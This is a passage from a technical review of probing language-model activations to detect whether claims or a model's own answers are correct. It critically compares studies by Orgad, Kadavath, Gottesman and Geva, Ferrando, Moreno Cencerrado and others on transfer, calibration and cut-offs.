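In nearly all of these experiments, a researcher chose the claim, so a probe's success does not show that the model would have produced the right answer itself. Marks and Tegmark chose statements that their models were very likely to understand, so their datasets cover few questions that the models might answer incorrectly.

The false statements also differ from the mistakes that models make. Azaria and Mitchell made theirs by taking a value from another row of a table, and the result is often absurd. Few models would generate the claim that hydrogen has atomic number 34. A model's wrong answers are usually ones to which it assigned a high probability, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. A probe that easily rejects random falsehoods may have much more trouble with these.

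Azaria and Mitchell also tested their classifier on sentences that a language model wrote. They gave OPT-6.7b a true statement, had it continue under greedy decoding, and collected 245 factual sentences from its output. Three people checked them, and 48.6 percent were true. Although the classifier had trained on all six topics, its accuracy at layer 20 was only 60 percent, compared with an average of 71 percent on researchers' statements. Accuracy at the best layer was 64 percent.

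Some of the classifier's errors came from its cut-off, which led it to call about 70 percent of the sentences true, perhaps because nearly everything a model writes is plausible. It ranked the sentences better than its accuracy suggests, with an AUROC of 0.76 at the best layer. After Azaria and Mitchell used 30 percent of the sentences to choose a stricter cut-off, accuracy on the rest rose to 71 percent. Some of the remaining errors may be due to wrong labels. The judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, though it is true in winter. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later tested more directly whether probes trained on statements also work for question answering.

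## Probes on answers the model has just written

Answer probes, like truth probes, read a complete claim. But the model wrote the claim, so the label records whether the model answered correctly.

### How researchers label the answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, gave a model questions with known answers, such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?", and let it write freely under greedy decoding. They labelled each response correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference answer, then trained logistic regression on the stored activations to predict these labels. They did this for ten datasets and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and left out questions the model refused to answer.

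Grading free text is harder than labelling a statement from a table. Orgad and colleagues counted a response as correct if the reference answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative. They checked this rule by hand and found it accurate in almost all cases. The exception was one dataset where it rejected correct answers, so they used a language model to grade that dataset. The probe will learn any mistakes the grader makes consistently.

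The errors are also more plausible than the random falsehoods in Azaria and Mitchell's statements. When Orgad and colleagues asked Mistral-7b-instruct which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, it answered "Caerleon" in 29 of 30 samples. The right answer is Blaenavon, but Caerleon is also a town in southeast Wales.

Another difference is that greedy decoding produces only one answer per question. In the statement datasets, the same subjects appear in both true and false sentences. Here, the correct answers come mostly from questions that are easy for the model, and the incorrect ones from questions that are hard for it. A probe can therefore score well by detecting hard questions, without evaluating the answer.

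### The exact-answer token

A chat model asked for the capital of Connecticut may write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" and keep going. Earlier researchers usually probed the last token of such a response. Orgad and colleagues instead looked for the exact-answer tokens, which they define as the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, regardless of what follows them. In this response, those are the tokens of "Hartford".

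They trained probes at every layer and at positions from the end of the question to the end of the response. The signal was strong right after the question, weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer and rose again slightly towards the end. The table gives AUROCs for two chat models on trivia questions (TriviaQA), on sentences where the model must decide which of two occupations a pronoun refers to (Winobias), and on arithmetic word problems (Math). The last two rows use no probe. One uses the lowest raw score the model gave to any token of the exact answer, and the other comes from asking the model whether its answer is true.

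| Method | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, Math | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, Winobias | Llama 3, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Lowest token score | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
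| Asking the model | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The position makes sense because activations before "Hartford" cannot depend on that word, and those well after it also help predict the rest of the sentence, which may weaken the signal. On TriviaQA, the Mistral probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, did better than the one at the end of the response.

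The probe's lead over token probabilities is smaller than it appears in the table. In the versions of these models without chat training, the probability of the least likely answer token scored 0.85 and 0.82 on TriviaQA, and the exact-answer probe scored 0.84 and 0.82. In the chat versions, the token-probability scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79, while the probe's scores barely changed. On trivia, the probe does better mainly because token probabilities are less informative in chat models.

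The way Orgad and colleagues located the exact answer may also have leaked information about correctness to the probe. On open-ended questions, they searched the response for the reference answer and, if it was missing, had Mistral-7b-instruct pick out the short answer. Correct and incorrect answers were therefore located by different methods, which might differ slightly in where they end an answer. This cannot explain the whole gain. On a task with only three possible answers, where simple rules could find the answer whether or not it was correct, the score for Mistral-7b-instruct still rose from 0.85 at the last token to 0.93 at the exact answer.

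Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, object that finding the exact answer requires the reference answer, which nobody has when a system is in use. The method just described does require it, but a model can instead extract the short answer from its own response. When Orgad and colleagues had each model do this on 1,000 trivia questions, extraction succeeded 95 to 99 percent of the time, though it required an extra call to a language model.

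Wang and colleagues propose reading the activation at the last token of the first sentence instead, since models usually state their answer in that sentence. This improved every detection method they tested. The gain was much larger for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than for a Mistral chat model, because the Llama model often kept writing until it hit the 30-token limit. When asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, for example, it began with "No" and ended with "So the answer is yes", so a probe at the end of the response would read an activation that follows two contradictory answers.

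### From statements to answers

If a truth probe detects truth in general, it should also work on answers. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, using simple statements about six topics in plain and negated form. They then tested the probes on two question-answering datasets without retraining them.

One dataset was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The correct option for each question was paired with one incorrect option. Exam writers wrote these options, so MMLU mainly tests whether a truth probe can handle a change of format. The other dataset was TriviaQA, for which the model wrote 20 sampled answers to each question, so the wrong answers were the model's own.

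The probes carried over to both, and generally did better when the prompt began with worked examples. On MMLU, making three of the five examples wrong made almost no difference. The probes apparently responded to the final question and answer, and the examples mostly helped by establishing the format.

Probes trained on MMLU itself generally did worse on held-out MMLU questions than probes trained on the simple statements. One explanation is that an 8-billion-parameter model hasn't learned the answers to many exam questions. The activations for those questions may contain little information about the label, so training on them would add noise. Training on simple facts that the model has learned could give a less noisy direction, even for harder material.

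Bao and colleagues also used one of the statement-trained probes to filter the sampled trivia answers, 55.3 percent of which were correct. The probe accepted 80.3 percent of all the answers, and 64.1 percent of those it accepted were correct, so it removed about 35 percent of the wrong answers and 7 percent of the right ones. This is useful but far from the near-perfect separation that truth probes achieve on simple statements.

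Even this result doesn't show that the probe can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The filter pooled answers to many questions, so it could have worked partly by rejecting all answers to obscure questions.

### Choosing between answers to the same question

Removing the effect of the question requires comparing the probe's scores for different answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one that the exact-answer probe scored highest. They compared the accuracy of these selections with that of greedy decoding, a random sample and the most frequent answer. The results below are for Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, with questions grouped by how the 30 answers were distributed.

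| Questions | Greedy | Random sample | Most frequent | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| Mostly correct | 88% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time, right answer at least once | 11% | 15% | 0% | 53% |
| Right and wrong answers about equally common | 32% | 45% | 50% | 78% |
| More than ten different answers, including the right one | 23% | 19% | 38% | 56% |

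On the Welsh World Heritage question, the probe correctly chose the single "Blaenavon" over 29 instances of "Caerleon". Overall, though, it gained only four points over taking the most frequent answer, because it also overruled some majorities that were right.

The 53 percent for questions with a dominant wrong answer is less impressive than it looks. A probe tends to give identical answers similar scores, so it effectively chooses between the different answers, not between the 30 samples. If it scored "Caerleon" and "Blaenavon" at random, it would choose "Blaenavon" about half the time, even though a randomly drawn sample would be "Blaenavon" only one time in 30. The questions with more than ten different answers are better evidence, because random scoring would pick the right answer less than one time in ten and the probe picked it 56 percent of the time.

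The result also varies between models. In Mistral-7b without chat training, the probe's choices on TriviaQA were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the most frequent answer. On arithmetic, the probe's choices were right 60 percent of the time and the most frequent answer 49 percent.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can encode the correct answer and still repeatedly generate a wrong one. They suggest that training a model to produce likely text may favour a common answer over a correct one. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the activations help to recognise a right answer once the model has written it. When none of the 30 samples was correct, the probe had no right answer to select.

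They also tried to predict from the greedy answer's activations which group a trivia question belonged to. Across the four models, probes detected questions to which the model gave more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67. On trivia, the probes were therefore much better at detecting that a model was unsure than that it was consistently wrong. Consistent errors were easier to detect on Winobias and Math, where AUROCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.91.

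### Transfer from one task to another

All the exact-answer probes above were trained and tested on the same task. Orgad and colleagues also tested probes across their ten datasets, reporting either the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC, whichever was larger. Under this rule, a probe that ranks answers backwards with an AUROC of 0.3 gets 0.7, and no probe can score below 0.5. Someone using such a probe on a new task without labels would not know to reverse it. Most of the scores were above 0.5, but because of this rule they are weaker evidence of a universal truth signal than they first appeared to be.

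Probes tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on rarely did better than the lowest token score in the exact answer, which needs no training. Most exceptions were between tasks that require similar skills, such as from one factual recall dataset to another, or from one common-sense reasoning dataset to another. Orgad and colleagues infer that models have several truth signals, each specific to a skill.

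Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found a similar pattern in three newer models. They trained probes on the models' answers to questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and used a language model to grade the answers. Probes trained on one general-knowledge dataset also worked on the others, while those trained on biology or mathematics mostly worked only on their own subject.

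They then compared the directions. In the main model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the pair with the best transfer was above 0.7. They also trained sparse probes, which set most weights to zero. For most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared fewer than 15 percent of the dimensions they used.

"Orthogonal" is a strong word for a cosine just under 0.5, which is an angle of just over 60 degrees. Two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. The cosine also accounted for only 35 percent of the variation in how much performance dropped between tasks, and Ying and colleagues had found that truth probes can transfer almost perfectly despite a cosine near zero. Sparse probes have a related weakness. When several dimensions carry the same information, training may keep one for one task and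 a different one for another.

Azizian and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on angles. They took the probes for six tasks and used labels from the seventh task to find the weighted sum of the six directions that worked best on it. This combination still did worse than a probe trained from scratch on the seventh task, so the new probe used some information that no weighted sum of the six directions captured.

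### How a direction can be clean on one dataset and reversed on another

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied transfer in *The Confidence Manifold*, using answers that the model reads but did not write. Their main dataset, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions about popular misconceptions and supplies correct and incorrect answers. Probes trained and tested on it had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models.

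On this dataset, activations contained information about whether an answer was true that the model's replies did not. For Qwen2-7B, asking the model whether an answer was true scored 0.48, while comparing the activation's distances to the average correct and average incorrect activations scored 0.93. On three other, more ordinary datasets, both methods scored above 0.9. The direction also modestly affected a model's answers. Adding it while Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered new TruthfulQA questions lowered the error rate from 56 to 52 percent, and subtracting it raised the rate to 61 percent. Random directions made almost no difference.

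But the probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a dataset of questions, passages and answers, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Probes retrained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and the cosine between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions had a magnitude of 0.08.

Directions almost at right angles might seem to imply a score near 0.5, not 0.18. But a score depends on the gap between the classes relative to the spread within them. If the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, then

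AUROC = Φ(gap / (σ√2))

where the gap is the average score of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. An AUROC of 0.18 requires a gap of about −1.3σ. If activations vary little along the probe's direction, σ is small, and even a slight overlap with the wrong sign can produce that gap.

An invented example shows where the wrong sign might come from. Suppose one number in the activation is higher for true answers, and a second is higher for claims that people often repeat. In a dataset of misconceptions, the false answers are the ones people often repeat, so the average activation for true answers minus the average for false answers might be (1, −2). In an ordinary quiz, people repeat the true answers more often, so the difference might be (1, 2). Projecting each difference onto a probe's direction gives the gap between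 the probe's average scores for true and false answers, up to a positive scale factor.

| Training data | Direction | Gap on misconceptions | Gap on quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | (1, −2) | 5 | −3 |
| Quiz | (1, 2) | −3 | 5 |
| Both equally | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Each single-dataset probe works well on its own dataset but ranks answers backwards on the other. Training on both cancels the feature whose relation to truth changes sign between them and keeps the one whose relation is stable. Bürger and colleagues found the same pattern with negation in place of popularity. Cho and colleagues do not identify what their directions encode, so popularity is only one candidate for TruthfulQA. The retrained probe's 0.99 on HaluEval may also mean that something simpler than truth, such as style or length, separates the answers there. Cho and colleagues found that length alone scored only 0.54,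 but they tested this on TruthfulQA, not HaluEval.

### What joint training repairs

Cho and colleagues tested joint training on TruthfulQA, two sets of science and common-sense questions, and a set of claims to verify. They trained on three of the four and tested on the one left out. The table shows average AUROCs on the three datasets other than TruthfulQA.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on three datasets |
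|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

GPT-2-Large is the smallest model here and the only one without chat training, so its failure could be due to either its size or its training. Mistral-7B improved from below chance to 0.81, as expected from the invented example. However, the averages exclude HaluEval, because Cho and colleagues considered its format too different, and so do not show that joint training fixes the most severe reversal.

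This is a harder test than the one that Ying and colleagues' jointly trained probe passed, since that probe had seen examples from every dataset. The result also appears to contradict that of Azizian and colleagues, who trained on six tasks, tested on the seventh, and found that performance dropped substantially whichever task they held out. Replacing the linear probe with a mixture of 16 small neural networks did not help. Including the target task in the training data brought performance to slightly below that of a probe trained on the target alone. The example's joint direction has the same drawback, since it falls short of the gap of 5 that each specialised probe achieves.

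Two differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Azizian and colleagues included mathematics, and joint training can only keep a feature that the tasks share. Their probes were also given one answer per question, so the directions could include signs that a question was hard, and those signs are unlikely to be the same for arithmetic as for obscure trivia. TruthfulQA has right and wrong answers to the same question, so signs of difficulty can't distinguish between them. Joint training may therefore work better for judging supplied answers than for predicting a model's own errors.

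The remaining option for using a probe on unfamiliar tasks is a stricter cut-off. Azizian and colleagues aimed to accept at most 30 percent of incorrect answers on a task outside the training data. With the ordinary cut-off, probes accepted 34 percent of incorrect answers on average, and 69 percent at the 80th percentile of test tasks. A calibration method designed for new tasks reduced these figures to 9 and 23 percent, but it also reduced the share of correct answers accepted from 52 to 24 percent.

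## Predicting correct factual answers from the question alone

Before a model starts its reply, there is no claim to judge, so a probe can only estimate how likely the answer is to be correct. Orgad and colleagues' probes did this fairly well at the end of the question, although their main interest was in finished answers. Other researchers have focused on predicting correctness before the reply, mostly for factual questions with short answers.

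### Training a model to forecast its own success

The best-known early work comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They used P(IK) to mean the model's success rate.

They attached a "value head" to the model, a small extra output that turns the activation at the last token into a number between 0 and 1. For each question in TriviaQA, they sampled 30 answers and put 30 copies of the question in the training set. If 20 answers were correct, 20 copies had the label "I know" and 10 had the label "I don't know". For that question, training minimises

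loss(p) = −20 log p − 10 log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 20/30. The head therefore learns a success rate, although every label is a yes or a no.

Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model along with the value head, so P(IK) is not a probe in the strict sense. Their results show that a model can learn to predict whether it will answer correctly, but not that its activations already contained a prediction that a linear probe could find. They also tried having models state their confidence in words, but saw no major gains in early experiments and continued with the value head.

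The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on new trivia questions. When it estimated a 70 percent chance of answering correctly, about 70 percent of its sampled answers were correct. The table shows its results on other tasks after training on trivia alone and after training on every task except GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
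|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which here is 1 if more than half of the sampled answers were correct and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and estimating 0.5 for every question scores 0.25. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained head scored much worse than 0.25 because it gave low estimates to nearly every question. On arithmetic, it ranked questions better than it did on trivia but had a worse Brier score, so the problem was the overall level of its estimates. The GSM8K Brier scores are misleadingly good because the model failed most of those problems, so any low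 estimate was usually close to the outcome.

Four of the five improvements in the right-hand columns are unsurprising, because the head had trained on those tasks. The head had not trained on GSM8K in either case, but the wider training still raised its AUROC on that task from 0.624 to 0.752.

The head also responded to information in the prompt. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, P(IK) was 18 percent. It rose to 78 percent when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the head had trained only on questions without added context. A head that detected only obscure subjects should not have changed its estimate. Partial solutions to mathematics problems also raised P(IK). Wrong solutions raised it somewhat, while solutions to unrelated problems lowered it.

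A model can often answer a question correctly without knowing the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random would be right about three times in four. They also acknowledge that the head might learn how hard a question is for models in general. When they compared two 12-billion-parameter models, each gave estimates only 5 to 7 points higher on questions only it got right than on questions only the other got right.

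### Estimating risk from the query or the subject's name

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, trained a small nonlinear network to predict whether Llama2-7B's reply to a query would be a hallucination, meaning fluent text that is false or unsupported. The network's input was the model's activation at the last token of the query, and the model's weights were kept fixed. Across 15 kinds of task, including question answering, summarisation and translation, the network's accuracy averaged 84.3 percent. Asking Llama2 whether it could answer was of little use, because it nearly always answered yes.

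The labels came from three automatic measures of quality, with no human checks. Replies received a label only if all three measures agreed, which probably made the classes easier to separate. The network did not transfer well between tasks. After training on question answering, it was right 73.3 percent of the time on new question-answering datasets and 65.1 percent of the time on translation. After training on translation, it was right only 37.5 percent of the time on question answering.

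Much of what the network detected was not specific to Llama2. Activations from another model, Mistral-7B, predicted Llama2's failures on question answering with 81.0 percent accuracy, compared with 82.6 percent for Llama2's own activations. On the other three tasks Ji and colleagues compared, accuracy was 2 to 4 points lower with Mistral's activations than with Llama2's.

If a probe can make a forecast from the whole question, the name of its subject may be enough for a rougher one. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tested this with a probe that they call KEEN. They gave a model the words "This document describes" followed by a name, such as Napoleon, and averaged the activations at the name's last token over three layers, about three-quarters of the way through the network. From this average z, the probe estimates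 how many questions about the subject the model will answer correctly:

estimated accuracy = σ(θ · z)

Here θ contains the probe's weights, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The researchers used 3,472 subjects with about five questions each. For six models, the estimates correlated with the measured accuracy on new subjects at 0.58 to 0.68. The subject's Wikipedia page views correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32.

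That comparison somewhat understates how well popularity predicts accuracy, because page views are extremely uneven and a few famous subjects can dominate the correlation. When Gottesman and Geva used a logarithm of the views with a threshold, popularity did nearly as well as the probe at predicting the factual accuracy of biographies written by Vicuna 13B, with a correlation of 0.65 against 0.66. The probe's advantage was larger in the other tests.

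Gottesman and Geva's fine-tuning experiment shows that a probe on a subject's name can overestimate how well the model will answer questions about that subject. They trained LLaMA2-7B further on articles about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. On average, the model's accuracy on the chosen subject rose by 0.16 and the probe's estimate by 0.18. But accuracy on 85 other subjects fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the estimate barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.49. Gottesman and Geva then copied the subject's activations past most of the later layers, which restored nearly all the lost accuracy. The model still stored the facts but had stopped producing them.

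KEEN cannot identify which facts a model is missing. It might estimate that a model will answer 55 percent of questions about Napoleon correctly, but this doesn't show whether the model can name the military academy he attended.

### Features for known and unknown names

KEEN's scores correlate with accuracy, but this doesn't show whether the model uses a similar signal. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signals that affect whether a model answers. They studied the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

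Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each vector d is a direction that the autoencoder learned from general text, b is a constant, and most of the amounts a are zero for any one activation. Researchers call each dictionary entry a latent or a feature. The researchers here used labels only to choose among directions the autoencoder had already learned, whereas labels determine the direction of a probe.

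They collected tens of thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs, then asked the model for facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the cases in between. For each feature, they then calculated

separation = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

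and the reverse for features that mark unknown names. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types of name, so that a feature for famous athletes alone would not qualify. The best features came from the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented names "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men".

Rare names contain less predictable tokens, but these features are unlikely to be simply detecting unusual text, because their correlation with token probability was at most 0.07. A test on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended gave a more mixed result. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature was active on 53 percent of the titles and the known-name feature on 6 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 76 and 13 percent. The unknown-name feature was active more often in both models, as expected for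 new songs, but using it to detect unfamiliar songs in Gemma 2 2B would miss nearly half of them.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the activations of the chat version of each model on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time. Adding the known-name direction made it refuse slightly less often, and it made up details about Wilson Brown, an invented player. Both directions came from an autoencoder trained on the version without chat training, so chat training seems to have made refusal depend on a signal the model already had.

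The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations themselves. Changes of that size show that a direction can control refusal, but not that it does so at its normal strength. The effect was also uneven. At a strength of 400, the model said it could find no information about Leo Barnhorst, a player it did not know, but at 500 it described him as a soccer player. Ferrando and colleagues got better evidence without adding vectors. They edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply.

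They also found a way these features could affect the answer. In later layers, some attention heads copy facts about a subject, such as a player's team, from the name to the position where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced that attention even for names the model knew, and adding the known-name direction increased it. The steering and attention results were both weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the known-name direction did not reduce refusals.

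Recognising a name is different from answering a particular question correctly. To study correctness, Ferrando and colleagues searched for features whose activity before the answer differed between right and wrong replies, excluding questions the model refused. They read the activation at the last of the marker tokens that open the model's turn. The best single feature in Gemma 2B had an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

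A later paper, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), searched 32,768 features in a small model and found none specific to invented answers. It did find one that produces the opening word of a refusal. The features most active before wrong answers concerned topic, phrasing and format. This would be expected if refusal were the default and recognising a name switched it off, because a wrong answer would then need only a name familiar enough to stop the refusal, with no separate signal. However, the search covered only single features in one model, so a combination of features could still mark wrong answers.

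### One direction across six models

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues returned to the simplest kind of probe, difference of means, to test whether one direction learned from general trivia would work on other subjects. They tested six open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all far weaker than today's best. Each prompt contained three example questions with answers, followed by the question itself, and the models answered using greedy decoding.

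They first set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions for choosing a layer. Early layers did poorly, and results levelled off about halfway through the network. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B but 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They then trained the direction at the chosen layer on about 48,500 other trivia questions and tested it on held-out trivia and five further datasets. The five datasets covered the countries that cities are in, notable people's birth years, Olympic gold medallists, simple calculations, and GSM8K problems.

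One baseline was the model's stated confidence, as a percentage, that it could answer. The other was a classifier trained on an embedding of the question instead of the model's activations. The embedding is a list of 3,072 numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes from the text. The table gives AUROCs for three of the six models, with logistic regression as the classifier in the embedding baseline.

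| Model | Method | TriviaQA | Cities | Birth years | Medals | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Probe | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Question text | 0.759 | 0.672 | 0.583 | 0.568 | 0.449 | 0.573 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Stated confidence | 0.580 | 0.694 | 0.594 | 0.665 | 0.913 | 0.598 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe | 0.758 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
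| Qwen 2.5 7B | Question text | 0.807 | 0.708 | 0.723 | 0.622 | 0.400 | 0.584 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Stated confidence | 0.643 | 0.758 | 0.637 | 0.531 | 0.517 | 0.513 |
| Mistral 7B | Probe | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.760 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Mistral 7B | Question text | 0.846 | 0.710 | 0.673 | 0.638 | 0.493 | 0.559 |
| Mistral 7B | Stated confidence | 0.570 | 0.705 | 0.625 | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.525 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text baseline beat the probe for five of the six models. A stronger classifier on the same embeddings, based on decision trees, beat the probe for all six, with AUROCs of 0.834 to 0.898. The question's text was therefore more useful than the model's internals for predicting success on more trivia. How well the text predicts success varies a lot between datasets. In *HARISSA* (2026), a classifier that used only the question's text reached 0.74 on BBH, a set of varied reasoning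 tasks, but 0.53 on medical exam questions.

The evidence for the probe comes from the other subjects. On birth years and cities, it beat both baselines in every model. Its lead on birth years was 6 to 12 points, smaller than the 10 to 22 points that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report in their text. Its lead on cities was 7 to 22 points. The individual results do not quite support their description of the probe as the strongest method on arithmetic and medals. On arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence scored 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the probe. On medals, Qwen's probe scored below the text baseline, and Mistral's scored less than one point above it.

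Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that activations contain a transferable signal of competence that is missing from the text. But the type of classifier may account for part of the gap. The activation probe used difference of means, a crude method that tends to fit its training data loosely, while the text baselines used methods that fit more closely. The text baselines with decision trees did better than those with logistic regression on trivia in every model, and worse in 27 of 30 comparisons on the other datasets. A difference of means on the text embeddings would have been a fairer comparison. It might have transferred better than either text baseline, though on cities it would have needed to do much better than they did to match the activation probe.

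GSM8K is the clearest failure for the trivia directions, with AUROCs between 0.499 and 0.601. The models had to give the final number without writing out any reasoning, and they solved only 10.7 to 44.3 percent of the problems. The choice of layer also contributed to the 70-billion-parameter model's poor result. At layer 32, its trivia direction scored 0.625 on GSM8K, up from 0.499, and 0.979 on arithmetic, up from 0.835. Picking a layer by its test score inflates the result, but a gap that large suggests that the best layer for trivia was a poor choice for calculation.

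### How many directions there are

The probe performed well when trained on 160 trivia questions, and with 2,560 it matched a probe trained on the full set. Larger models needed fewer examples. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as strong support for the claim that models represent correctness along a line. The support is weaker than they suggest, because difference of means estimates only two averages, and these settle after few examples whether the direction between them tracks correctness or something else, such as how obscure the subject is.

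They also trained a direction on each dataset separately and tested it on all the others. Each direction did reasonably well on held-out questions from its own dataset, though the medals direction usually did less well. The cities and birth years directions sometimes worked on other datasets, and the trivia direction transferred best overall. Directions transferred well between more pairs of datasets in Llama 3.3 70B than in any other model tested.

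Most pairs of directions were nearly at right angles, but the directions for cities and birth years were more similar to each other and to the trivia direction. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues infer that some of the directions capture cues specific to one dataset. Ying and colleagues found that directions with a low cosine similarity can still transfer well, so the transfer results are better evidence here, and they support much the same conclusion. A probe trained on varied trivia cannot rely on the quirks of one type of question, which probably explains why it transfers most widely.

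### When the ranking transfers but the cut-off does not

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also set a cut-off on the trivia questions and applied it unchanged to the other datasets. The table compares the results with those of a separate probe and cut-off trained on each dataset.

| Model and test set | AUROC of trivia probe | Accuracy of trivia probe and cut-off | Accuracy after training on the test subject |
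|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, cities | 0.880 | 79.7% | 80.8% |
| Mistral 7B, cities | 0.880 | 77.1% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, cities | 0.879 | 61.2% | 80.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, cities | 0.842 | 51.5% | 76.2% |
| Ministral 8B, cities | 0.840 | 50.0% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0.835 | 52.0% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, medals | 0.770 | 55.3% | 78.2% |

These are probably balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracy on correctly answered questions and the accuracy on the rest. On GSM8K, every model's figure was between 50.0 and 50.3 percent. Ordinary accuracy would have varied more, because the models solved very different shares of the problems. A balanced accuracy of 50 percent alongside a good AUROC means that nearly all the questions fell on the same side of the cut-off.

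The loss for Ministral can be worked out roughly. If the scores follow normal distributions, as in the earlier formula for the AUROC, the best balanced accuracy that any cut-off can give is

Φ(gap / 2σ)

where the gap, σ and Φ have the same meanings as before. An AUROC of 0.84 implies a gap of about 1.41σ, so a well-placed cut-off would have been right about 76 percent of the time. The trivia cut-off was no better than a coin toss, and a probe trained on cities managed 77.4 percent. Almost all of Ministral's shortfall on cities therefore came from the position of the cut-off, not from the direction.

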